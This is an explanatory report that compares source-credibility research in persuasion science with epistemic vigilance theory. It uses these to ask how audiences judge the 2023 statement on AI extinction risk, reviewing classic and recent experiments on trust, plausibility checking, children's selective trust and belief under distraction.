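# Epistemic vigilance, source credibility and warnings of AI extinction

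## What are the two accounts of why people believe a messenger?

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. In a well-known one-sentence example from 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It also listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build such AI, and noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

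The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that gives no argument or evidence. In its introduction, the organisers explain that they wanted to make a severe worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. So a reader new to the subject has little to go on in deciding whether to believe the statement, except who signed it and how plausible they already find the idea of AI killing everyone.

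The first account comes from persuasion science, a branch of social psychology that took shape around 1950 and studies source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a messenger is. Credibility raises or lowers the effect of a message. The second account is epistemic vigilance theory, which dates from 2010 and proposes that people guard against misinformation from others with mental checks, some on the speaker and some on the claim.

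### Source credibility

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, kept the words of a message fixed and changed only the name at the end. Students in an advanced history course at Yale each read a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions: whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Two of the articles carried names that the experimenters expected students to trust, and two carried names they expected students to distrust. For example, one student might read the submarine article as the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while another read the same words as coming from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Five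 days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, the students had given their views on the four questions and rated a long list of sources. About 94% of them rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for Pravda.

The source's name made a large difference to opinion. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0% under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. For the article on submarines, the figures were 36% and zero. For the article on cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. Students scored about the same on a quiz about the facts whichever source was named. Hovland and Weiss summed up a reader's attitude to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

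Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen, leaving net shifts since before the reading of roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland had already named this late rise the "sleeper effect". He and Weiss suggested that people remember an argument after they have stopped connecting it with its source. The main analysis rests on only 61 students, who attended all three sessions and read the articles because a lecturer asked them to. The study also had no anonymous version of the articles, so it cannot show how much Oppenheimer's name added and how much Pravda's took away.

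Hovland went on to write *Communication and Persuasion* (1953) with Irving Janis and Harold Kelley. The encyclopedia entry *Persuasive Communication* (2022) suggests that the field might not exist without that book. Mualla's *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising* (1986) quotes their definition, which splits credibility into "expertness" and "trustworthiness". Both are qualities that the audience perceives, so a signatory of the 2023 statement may be knowledgeable and sincere and still have no credibility with a reader who has never heard of him or who suspects a sales pitch. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of experiments, found that credible sources generally persuade more than others, but that credibility becomes a liability under some conditions.

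*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) explains why people believe a messenger by how much effort they put into judging the message. Weighing arguments is hard work, and people do it when they need to be right. Otherwise they fall back on a rule of thumb (a heuristic), such as that what experts say is usually true, or that one tends to agree with people one likes. To test this, Chaiken had undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should change its calendar. Just before this, the administrator had either praised undergraduates as responsible or complained that they were immature. He then gave either six arguments or two. Some readers expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss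 something else.

Readers who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more when they had seen six arguments, whether or not the administrator was likable. Readers with nothing at stake changed their opinions more when he was likable, however many arguments he gave. Chaiken varied likability, not expertise, but Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, report the same pattern for expertise. When a message had little personal relevance, highly expert sources persuaded people more than inexpert ones, whatever the quality of their arguments.

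Petty and Briñol work with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in 1981. "Elaboration" means careful thought about a message. The source serves as a simple cue when people think little, but it can affect them in several ways when they think more. A source of doubtful honesty can make an audience read more closely. An expert source can sway how people interpret an ambiguous argument, and can also make them more confident in whatever they thought while reading. This added confidence can backfire, because people who found an argument weak become surer of its weakness when they learn that it came from a good source. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects that broadly supported the model's central prediction, along with the complaint that the model is too flexible to refute. The complaint has some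 merit, because if credibility can have any of these effects, few results will count against the model unless the researcher has established in advance how hard the audience was thinking.

### Epistemic vigilance

The rival account comes from outside laboratory research on persuasion. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) drew on philosophy, linguistics, psychology and the study of child development. It proposed that humans evolved mental mechanisms for judging what others tell them, alongside the ability to communicate. The paper surveys existing work and sets out a research programme, and Sperber, Clément and colleagues called several of their own assumptions "rather speculative". One of the seven, the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, then spent a decade building the case. According to Harkness (2020), who reviewed the resulting book for the magazine UnHerd,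 he looked for research to answer his critics' questions, and some of what he found was decades old. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) examined common examples of human gullibility, including religion, propaganda, advertising and rumour, and concluded that mass persuasion mostly fails. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) made the argument at book length for general readers. By then Mercier was calling the mechanisms "open vigilance", because they let people accept more information as well as reject some.

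The theory contradicts the idea that people are gullible by default. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that God had given humans a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear, which he called the Principle of Credulity. Around 1990, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived a similar idea, arguing that people first accept whatever they understand and reject it, if at all, in a second step that takes effort. Sperber and colleagues asked how people who trusted by default would notice when to be suspicious unless they were already somewhat vigilant. They compared this vigilance to how people walk on a crowded pavement, unafraid of collisions because everyone loosely watches where others are going. On this view, trust between speakers and listeners rests on similar low-level watchfulness, which mostly goes unnoticed and sharpens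 when something looks wrong.

### How far are they rivals?

The two accounts describe a credible source in nearly the same way. Sperber and colleagues hold that a reliable informant needs competence, meaning true information on the topic, and benevolence, meaning the intention to share it with this audience. These are similar to the other account's expertise and trustworthiness. Sperber and colleagues cite Chaiken, and Petty and Cacioppo, but only as work of "indirect relevance" to vigilance in everyday talk. Checking whether audiences care about expertise and honesty would not show which account is right, because both expect that they do.

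The two accounts differ first on why people care who is speaking. Persuasion researchers began by cataloguing what makes a source effective and only later tried to explain it. Chaiken traced the rules of thumb people use to each person's past experience, so a cue can persuade whether or not it is a sign of reliability. She cites an experiment in which people who spoke faster seemed more credible and persuaded more, apparently without listeners having weighed the arguments any differently. Sperber and colleagues start instead from the conflict of interest between speaker and listener. The speaker wants to produce an effect, which a falsehood may do as well as the truth, while the listener gains only if the information is good. Listeners who could not tell the difference would do better to stop listening, and communication would collapse. Since it has not, they infer that people must be able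 to adjust their trust well enough to benefit from listening on average. Their theory therefore predicts that the cues people use track real reliability most of the time, which is a stronger claim than persuasion research needs to make.

The accounts also differ over whether people believe what they are told by default, though less sharply than Mercier's titles suggest. Gilbert's evidence came from an experiment in which people learned supposed Hopi vocabulary, such as "A Monishna is a star", and saw the word TRUE or FALSE a moment after each sentence. Distracting them while the verdict appeared led them to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues replied that nothing follows from a Monishna not being a star, so participants had no reason to attend to the verdict. They pointed to a 2005 study by Uri Hasson and colleagues, which used sentences that would matter to a listener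 if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. *Belief*, a later philosophical paper on Gilbert's side, cites evidence that people who take in information while distracted later use it as a premise in further reasoning, as they would a belief.

Persuasion science does not depend on Gilbert being right. In Chaiken's model, an inattentive reader follows the cue, and so rejects the message if the cue is bad. Sperber and colleagues allowed in 2010 that people might have some bias towards acceptance, which would be reasonable because most communication is honest. They did not claim that people lean towards doubt, as Mercier later did in *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an essay in the magazine *Reason*. He wrote that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas", and that people whose higher faculties are disrupted become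 more stubborn. This position is bolder than the founding paper's and easier to test.

For a warning of extinction, the most important difference between the two accounts is how they treat the claim itself. Sperber and colleagues argue that people are vigilant about a message's content separately from its source. In what they call coherence checking, and this report calls plausibility checking, people compare a claim with the background beliefs that come to mind in understanding it. Some claims fail this check no matter who makes them, such as "I am mute" said aloud. Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, gives the general rule that people reject any message that clashes with their prior beliefs, unless the source has earned their trust or supplies good arguments. Persuasion scientists also consider prior beliefs. Petty and Briñol call the position a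 message takes one of the most powerful sources of bias, since people who think about a message lean against one that opposes their views. But in their model this is one of many influences on the direction of a person's thoughts, whereas vigilance theorists make it a check that every message has to pass.

Hovland and Weiss's classic experiment is less help here than it looks. They picked topics on which student opinion was fairly evenly divided, and sources who could plausibly have argued either side. This let the effect of the name show clearly, but it also meant that no student was asked to believe anything outlandish. When the article carried a trusted name, 72% of the students who already agreed with it thought the facts justified its conclusion, against 50% of those who disagreed or had no view. Under a distrusted name the figures were 51% and 37%. By this measure, even on questions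 like the future of cinemas, prior agreement mattered about as much as whether the byline was Oppenheimer's or Pravda's.

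## How do the checks on competence, benevolence and plausibility work?

Epistemic vigilance theory starts with the question of why any animal pays attention to another's signals. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Mercier based his answer on work the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs published in the 1970s and 1980s. Signalling lasts only if senders and receivers both gain from it on average. Senders who lost by signalling would evolve to stop, and receivers who lost by paying attention would evolve to ignore the signals, much as animals living in dark caves can lose their sight.

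Even animals with opposed interests can communicate if the signal cannot be faked. When a pack of wild dogs approaches, some gazelles jump up and down on the spot, which biologists call stotting. Old, sick and injured gazelles cannot do it, so the dogs can take the jumping as good evidence that a chase would fail. Mercier contrasts this with a pregnant mother and her foetus, who have far more in common. The foetus does best with somewhat more food than it suits the mother to give, but it has no honest way of showing how much it needs. Both produce large amounts of hormones with opposing effects, and the mother ends up giving about as much as she would have given anyway.

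Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, point out that a few remarks, such as "I am not mute", are proof of their own truth, but most are not. Listeners therefore have to check what they are told. Sperber and colleagues think that dishonesty made this necessary more than ignorance did. Other people are wrong about as often as the listener is and know things the listener doesn't, so it might be worth relying on their competence without checking it. But their interests differ from the listener's, and sometimes they do best by deceiving.

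Mercier thinks our ancestors started out reluctant to accept what others communicated, and that openness and vigilance then grew together, rather than gullible ancestors slowly learning to resist better liars. Human babies understand pointing soon after their first birthday, while adult chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is. He takes the chimpanzees' behavior as a rough guide to how little our ancestors accepted from one another. In Reason he compares the change since then to the evolution of a varied diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves and refuse even those if they lie on a flat surface. Rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, so they have to be much more careful about poison. If he is right, we would expect people who are too tired or distracted to think to fall back on the older reluctance.

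This reasoning is indirect. Mercier admits that nobody knows how human ancestors communicated, and chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. The argument also shows only that listening is beneficial on average, so people could still make many bad judgements, as critics of the theory point out. It does explain why trust might depend on vigilance, as it does among walkers on a crowded pavement.

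### Understanding a claim and judging its source

Sperber and colleagues illustrate the first step with an example. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic, but he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. He could make the remark fit his own beliefs by taking it to mean that Joan has some money, as nearly everyone does, but then it would not answer his objection and would not be worth making.

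To reach this interpretation, Andy has to treat the remark briefly as if he were going to accept it. Sperber and colleagues call this a "stance of trust" and stress that it is tentative. Andy can understand exactly what Barbara means, decide that she is wrong about Joan, and learn something only about Barbara. So people who reject a message have not necessarily misunderstood it.

Sperber and colleagues suggest that Andy may be judging whether to believe Barbara while he is still working out what she means. In their account, the two processes start together and either can cut the other short. Judging the speaker means assessing her competence and benevolence, which vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Barbara may know a lot about Joan's finances and still have a motive to exaggerate them, since she wants the champagne. They also give the example of someone who is generally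 reliable on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people judge competence by who has had access to the facts and who has succeeded before. For news of a mutual friend, they believe whoever saw the friend most recently, and they remember which colleague fixed the computer. To judge benevolence, they consider what the speaker stands to gain, now and later. They distrust a brother's advice to fold at poker because his interests in the game are opposed to theirs, but they trust him elsewhere because a lie would damage a relationship they both value.

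Judging every speaker this carefully takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. Sperber and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces, some for a tenth of a second and some for as long as they liked. Ratings of trustworthiness made at a glance correlated at 0.73 with those made at leisure, slightly higher than the correlation for attractiveness. This shows that people judge trustworthiness very quickly, but the experiment did not test whether those judgments are accurate. Other research gives reason to doubt that they are, since people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. If vigilance works, it must rely mainly on what listeners know about a speaker's knowledge and motives.

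Suspicion of a speaker can also make people examine the claim more carefully. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez, who asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from a survey of a fictional town. Some conclusions came from a respected member of the community and others from a corrupt local politician. People were better at spotting invalid conclusions when the politician had drawn them. The speaker made no significant difference on valid conclusions, so distrust did not simply make people reject whatever the politician said. A well-designed check ought to work this way. The elaboration likelihood model allows for the same effect.

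### How early children choose whom to believe

Some of the best evidence for checks on the source comes from young children. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard experiment, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then give different names for an object the child has never seen. Preschool children prefer to believe the person who was right before. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, pooled 51 studies of children aged three to six. They found a medium-to-large tendency to trust the more knowledgeable informant, and a tendency of similar size to trust informants with good social qualities.

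Young children also consider the topic when choosing whom to ask. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that after meeting one person who is good at naming toys and another who is good at mending them, children ask the first what a toy is called and take a broken toy to the second. From the age of three, children ask adults about food and other children about toys. Between four and six, they start to prefer an accurate stranger over a familiar person who gets words wrong, although they generally like familiar people more. *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust* (Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues, 2024) reports that preschoolers would also rather learn words from a confident speaker than from a hesitant one.

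Distrust of people who mean harm develops more slowly. Sperber and colleagues report that three-year-olds already prefer a kind informant to an unkind one, even when they know about the informant's character only from someone else. Children get much better at handling deception around age four, when they also become more willing and able to deceive others. Mercier and Sperber say the ability to distrust a malicious informant develops in stages between three and six.

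These checks have gaps. *Living in a digital ecology* reports an experiment comparing three- and four-year-olds' trust in people, robots and voice assistants. The children trusted the machines according to how accurate they had been, but they kept trusting humans who had been wrong. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) sums up a 2011 study by Koenig and Jaswal, which found that children do not assume an expert in one area knows about others, but do assume that an incompetent person is incompetent more widely.

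The age of these children is consistent with the idea that vigilance evolved. It does not rule out Chaiken's view that people learn their cues from experience, because a four-year-old has already spent years listening to people. The standard experiment is also easier than many judgements adults have to make. A child who knows what a ball is called can tell immediately which speaker is unreliable, but an adult listening to an expert on an unfamiliar subject usually does not know enough to check what the expert says.

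### When a claim contradicts what the listener believes

Listeners also check the claim itself against what they already believe. They could not compare each new remark with everything they know, but Sperber and colleagues argue that they don't need to. To understand Barbara's remark about Joan, Andy has to think about what champagne costs and what Joan probably earns, and the same few beliefs let him notice that the remark does not fit. This check takes almost no extra effort, but it is imperfect because it uses only the beliefs that happen to come to mind.

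If people see or hear for themselves that a belief is wrong, they usually just correct it. Someone who thought Joan was in the garden and then hears her talking in the living room stops thinking she is in the garden. When the information comes from someone else, Sperber and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The listener rejects the claim, because the source seems unreliable. Their example is a drunk in the street who says that there is a white elephant around the corner.
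- The listener corrects the old belief, because the source has authority and the belief was only a guess. You took Gil to be in his early twenties, and he tells you that he is 29.
- The listener is confident of both and has to revise one of them. You took Gil to be in his early twenties, and Lucy, whom you trust, says that he must be in his early thirties. You can keep your estimate and trust Lucy a little less, or trust her and change your estimate.

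The conflict can also be indirect. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is only 22. The two claims are logically compatible, but you are sure that it takes many years to become a doctor, so you have to doubt either Lucy or Gil's profession. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence. Mercier and Sperber say that with a highly trusted speaker, this will often mean accepting the claim.

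The 2010 paper gives no formula for this choice. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, can show how it depends on both the claim and the speaker. Suppose that Lucy answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly nine times out of ten. If you thought a claim had an even chance of being true, then hearing it from Lucy should raise your estimate to 90%. If you gave it only a 1% chance, the result is

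(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. You should take the claim more seriously than before and still think that Lucy has probably made one of her rare mistakes. If she were wrong only once in a thousand times, her word should take you from 1% to about 91%. So a source who is good enough to settle an ordinary question may be nowhere near good enough for a very surprising one, and a listener who remains doubtful need not be stubborn or hostile. Whether real listeners follow anything like this rule is a separate question.

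A claim that fails the check should leave people's beliefs roughly unchanged. Mercier's example is someone who thinks the Nile is 5,000 miles long and hears that it is 3,000. At worst, this person ignores the correction, but they don't decide that the river must be 6,000 miles long. Mercier knows of at least two studies in which a correction pushed people further in the wrong direction, one on the Iraq War and one on a vaccine, and of dozens or even hundreds in which people moved in the expected direction.

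### Getting past a failed check

A speaker whose claim seems implausible can still get it accepted through argument or, more simply, through trust. Mercier says that if he thought one computer was better than another, but a friend he knew to be an expert disagreed, he might take the friend's word for it. A speaker who isn't yet trusted can try to earn trust, for example by mentioning that she is a doctor when discussing health. But the listener then has to believe that she is a doctor and that she has no other motive.

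A speaker can use argument when she expects the listener to reject a bare claim. For example, Andy remarks that Steve does not seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. She therefore mentions that Steve has been visiting New York often lately. Andy may have noticed the trips himself, or he may take her word for them. Either way, once he considers them, a girlfriend in New York becomes a likely explanation, and it is harder for him to accept the visits and still doubt the girlfriend.

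Barbara has changed which of his beliefs Andy uses to judge her claim. Plausibility checking draws on whatever comes to mind, and Andy had not thought of the visits. In another version of the story, Andy mentions the visits himself without seeing the connection, and Barbara only has to point it out. She does not need him to think of her as an authority on Steve's love life. Sperber and colleagues credit the philosopher Paul Grice with noticing that when someone presents a proof, the listener is supposed to accept the conclusion because of the premises, not because they trust the speaker.

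According to Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved mainly to help people find arguments that will convince others and judge the arguments others give them. This would explain why people are one-sided when they defend their own views and more careful when they judge someone else's. Some of their strongest evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule about what is printed on them. Only about 10% of people solve it alone, but 80% got it right when they worked in groups. Transcripts of the discussions show that most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong.

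In a puzzle like this, everyone can see the cards and someone can demonstrate the right answer, but most arguments about the world depend on facts that the listener has to accept from somebody. Barbara's argument would have failed if Andy had not noticed Steve's trips and had thought she was making them up, so trust still matters when a speaker gives an argument. People may also refuse to consider an argument at all. In *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (2012), Mercier suggests that people strongly committed to a view tend to reject contrary information without reasoning about it, partly because they do not want to appear to be often wrong.

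Most messages to a mass audience can rely on neither trust nor argument. Mercier gives the example of an advertisement on the underground. Passengers know which company paid for it, but they know nothing about its competence, suspect its motives and get no extended argument. With so little else to go on, they respond mainly according to whether the message fits what they already believe. Surprising news from science can still reach the public, but only through long chains of people who trust or convince one another.

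### Beliefs that people act on and beliefs that they only hold

People may accept a claim in different ways. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, calls a belief intuitive if a person treats it as a fact and draws conclusions from it without thinking about how they came to hold it. For example, someone who hears the doorbell believes that there is a person at the door. A reflective belief comes with a reason for accepting it, which may be an argument or the authority of whoever said it.

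One of Sperber's examples is a girl called Lisa, who thinks that "Sun" is the name of a single object. Her science teacher tells the class that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa trusts him, so she will repeat the claim and agree with anyone else who makes it, but she has only a vague idea of what it means. She takes as plain fact only that her teacher, who knows about such things, said that there are millions of "suns". Sperber thinks that many religious beliefs work like this, and that most scientific beliefs are reflective too, since even an expert has to think through the evidence for them.

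People can also form intuitive beliefs from what others tell them. If a railway employee says that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, a passenger will soon treat the time as a plain fact, and may remember it after forgetting who said it. Mercier says that if his wife tells him she will be at home tonight, he acts as if he had seen her there.

Mercier puts more weight on behaviour. He told 80,000 Hours that reflective beliefs tend to have little effect on what people do, even though they can be held as confidently as intuitive ones. He compares two people who believe in a conspiracy. One has seen their boss shredding documents, and is frightened, keeps quiet, and at most contacts a journalist anonymously. The other believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, and says so in public without fear, although an agency that powerful and ruthless would be dangerous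 to accuse. In *Reason*, Mercier makes the same point about the belief that Democratic officials were abusing children in a pizza restaurant. Most people who believed this did no more than leave the restaurant a one-star review.

Mercier does not think such people are lying, or that reflective beliefs are always false. He is certain that the Earth is spinning and moving round the Sun, but this belief does not make him feel motion sick. Some reflective beliefs have little effect because nobody knows what to do about them. Others bring social rewards, such as the respect of people who share them, and have no drawbacks for the believer. Mercier thinks people are less vigilant about beliefs that matter little to them, which is how he explains why vigilant people can hold very strange beliefs.

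Sperber and Mercier describe slightly different things. Sperber distinguishes the two kinds of belief by how a person holds them, and his definition does not rule out reflective beliefs leading to action. Mercier and Sperber list doctors among the people on whose authority we hold reflective beliefs, and patients do take the pills their doctors prescribe. If people came to believe, because experts had said so, that AI could cause human extinction, their belief would be reflective in Sperber's sense. Whether they acted on it would depend partly on whether they could see anything to do.

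### Which way the mistakes lean

Mercier thinks that people are generally good at deciding whom to trust, and that when they are wrong they usually trust too little. Part of his evidence is from experiments where people estimate something, such as the length of the Nile, and then see someone else's estimate. If the other person is equally well informed, it would make sense to move about halfway toward their estimate, but Mercier says that people move only about a third of the way on average. If they can explain to each other how they know, the better-informed person has more influence.

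In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, including Mercier, found that none of the established explanations for this reluctance fitted their results. They suggest that it is a useful habit because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. This gives a reason why the habit might have evolved but doesn't show that it did. It also means that people stay on their guard even when a speaker has little reason to lie, for example about the length of a river.

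Mercier also points out that people who refuse vaccines or believe in conspiracy theories have nearly always heard the correct account and rejected it. He therefore sees their main mistake as too little trust. But most of them have also accepted a false account from somebody, so the same cases could be evidence of too much trust. The experiments with estimates are better evidence, because researchers can compare how far people moved their estimates with how far they should have.

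Mercier explains why mistakes would lean this way by imagining a neighbour who asks to borrow a drill. If you refuse, you lose only the chance that the neighbour would have returned the favour one day. If you agree, you risk losing the drill. That loss is also immediate and easy to imagine, while the benefit is distant and vague. This explanation fits warnings less well, because someone who ignores a true flood warning can lose their house. But precautions still require some sacrifice today, while the flood is only a possibility, so people may put off believing a warning just as easily.

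## Where do the two accounts predict different results, and what do experiments show?

Both accounts expect audiences to care about expertise and honesty, so the useful experiments are on four questions where vigilance theorists expect a different answer from other researchers, not all of whom study source credibility. On two of these questions, whether people believe by default and how distraction affects them, their sharpest disagreement is with Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), who argued in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* that people accept every claim in the act of understanding it.

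| Question | Epistemic vigilance | The rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Do people believe what they hear by default? | No. They start checking a claim while they are still working out what it means. | Gilbert: yes. They can reject a claim only afterwards, with effort. |
| Does distraction make people easier to persuade? | No. According to Mercier, they stop changing their minds. | Gilbert: yes. Elaboration likelihood model: yes if the arguments are weak, no if they are strong. |
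| How much can an expert do for an extreme claim? | Little, unless people trust the expert enough to give up a firm belief. | Source credibility: a good deal, and more the more credible the expert is. |
| Does the source matter if the arguments stay the same? | Not much if people can judge the arguments themselves, more if they suspect the speaker's motives. | Source credibility: yes, above all when people are not thinking hard. |

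### Do people believe what they hear by default?

Gilbert and colleagues explain the question with two libraries. One puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so a book without a tag hasn't been sorted yet. The other tags only the fiction, which saves a lot of work, but anyone who picks up a new, untagged novel will take it for fact. They credit the first system to Descartes and the second to Spinoza, and they think human memory uses the second, so that disbelieving a claim takes an extra step. Both systems give the same answers once the librarian has finished tagging, so telling them apart requires interrupting her before then.

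In one experiment, 35 women at the University of Texas were told they would be learning Hopi vocabulary, but the words were nonsense. Each student saw 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, and on most trials the word TRUE or FALSE followed. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. At the end, the computer went through the list, asking, for example, whether a twyrin was a doctor.

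When no tone interrupted them, students correctly identified 55% of both the true and the false sentences. When a tone did, they still identified 58% of the true sentences, but only 35% of the false ones. They mistook false sentences for true 33% of the time when interrupted, against 21% when not. When the test included sentences they had never seen, they called 8% of them false and only 3% true, so they were not simply answering "true" when unsure. They also reacted a little more slowly to a tone that came after FALSE than to one that came after TRUE (577 milliseconds against 537), which is what we would expect if rejecting a claim took extra effort. In another study in the same paper, merely reading a false sentence made people more likely to think it was true later.

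The experiment is small for so large a conclusion. Each student had only two interrupted sentences of each kind, and the rise from 21% to 33% fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The nonsense words are a bigger problem. Gilbert and colleagues wanted students to rely on the verdict rather than prior knowledge. That made for a clean test of memory, but it gave students no way to judge whether a sentence was plausible. Sperber and colleagues add that people who must guess about a remark that means nothing to them may as well guess that it is true, since somebody asserted it.

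Vigilance theorists cite a 2005 study by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov against Gilbert. The study kept Gilbert's distraction but replaced his vocabulary with short descriptions of people. Some descriptions tell you little if they are false. For example, hardly anybody walks barefoot to work, so you learn little from hearing that a particular man does not. Others tell you a lot, since a man who is not liberal is probably conservative. Gilbert's pattern appeared only with descriptions that tell you little if false. Hasson's team suggested that people store "not liberal" as "conservative", which needs no "false" tag. This explanation is about how people remember denials and has little to do with guarding against liars, so the study is stronger evidence against Gilbert's account than for Sperber's.

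Other experiments bear on plausibility more directly. In 2009 Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann found Gilbert's pattern with statements that participants knew little about, such as that toothpaste contains sulphur, but not with statements they could check against solid knowledge, such as that soft soap is edible. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. Participants mistook false claims for true more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. Belief by default cannot produce that reversal, but it would occur if people lost track of whether they had been told a claim was true or false and went by how likely it sounded. The result comes from a conference abstract that gives no figures, so it deserves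 less weight than the full studies.

Guessing may account for much of what is left. In 2016 Chris Street and Alan Kingstone found that distraction made people answer "true" more often when "true" and "false" were the only options, but not when they could also answer "unsure". (Gilbert's students could answer "no information", which is not quite the same as "unsure".) Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model that separately estimates how often people remember a claim, how often they remember the verdict on it, and which way they guess when they don't.

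In one experiment, 208 German speakers saw 60 advertising claims for invented brands, such as a claim that a jam consisted of fruit cooked without additives. A green thumbs-up marked some claims as true, a red thumbs-down marked others as false, and the rest had no badge. If memory tags only falsehoods, people should remember the red badges better than the green ones, because memory would store a claim marked true in the same way as an unchecked one. They remembered both equally well, whether most of the claims they saw were true or most were false. The participants were not distracted, so the experiment tests how memory stores truth and falsity, but not what happens when an interruption prevents this.

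The strongest evidence that people check claims without being asked comes from a spelling task. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) showed readers claims about disputed scientific questions and asked only about the spelling. Readers took longer to confirm the spelling of false claims than of true ones when the claims went against their beliefs, but truth made no significant difference when the claims suited their beliefs. A further experiment with 226 people, which also measured what they knew about each subject, had the same result. Abendroth and Richter also cite an earlier study that found people are quicker to approve the grammar of an opinion they share.

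Readers do compare claims with what they already believe, even when nobody asks them to, as Sperber and colleagues proposed. But this does not test the claims against the facts, and false claims that agreed with readers' beliefs caused no hesitation. When Abendroth and Richter asked participants directly whether claims were true, participants made more mistakes about false claims that matched their beliefs.

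*Belief* still defends the opposite view, that people often believe a claim without weighing its plausibility, the reliability of its source, or whether it fits their earlier beliefs. That may be right for claims people know nothing about and have no stake in, like the meaning of "twyrin". For other claims, these experiments favour vigilance theory over Gilbert, but they give no reason to prefer vigilance theory to persuasion science, which does not depend on Gilbert being right.

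### Does distraction make people easier to persuade?

If disbelief takes an extra step, then people too busy or tired to take it should believe more. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies this to people who look up medical questions online under stress or time pressure, and who may therefore automatically accept what they read without taking that step. Mercier expects the reverse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that tired and distracted people stop changing their minds, which is sensible because they would probably judge the arguments badly.

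Mercier's examples are brainwashing and subliminal advertising. During the Korean War, captors starved, beat and exhausted prisoners of war and made them read Mao for hours. Mercier says this killed many prisoners and converted almost none. He also says that someone made up the original evidence that a cinema could sell more Coca-Cola by flashing its name on the screen too fast for anyone to notice, in order to sell books. Neither example isolates the effect of fatigue. Prisoners had good reason to distrust the men who were beating them, whether or not they were rested, and a brand name contains little argument to evaluate, however long it stays on the screen.

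The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the effect of distraction depends on what people would have thought without it, because distraction gets in the way of thinking. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested this in 1976, before Petty and Cacioppo had named the model. They played students a recorded case for raising tuition fees, with either good or weak arguments, and had them keep track of flashes on a screen as they listened. Distraction made the good arguments less persuasive and the weak ones more persuasive. Distracted students missed flaws in the weak arguments that students who could listen properly noticed.

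This does not fit a simple rule that distracted people stop changing their minds. Mercier could answer that attentive students who heard a weak case for paying more became more opposed to it, while distraction only kept other students at their original view. His claim is about how much people change their views, so testing it requires a comparison with people who heard no argument.

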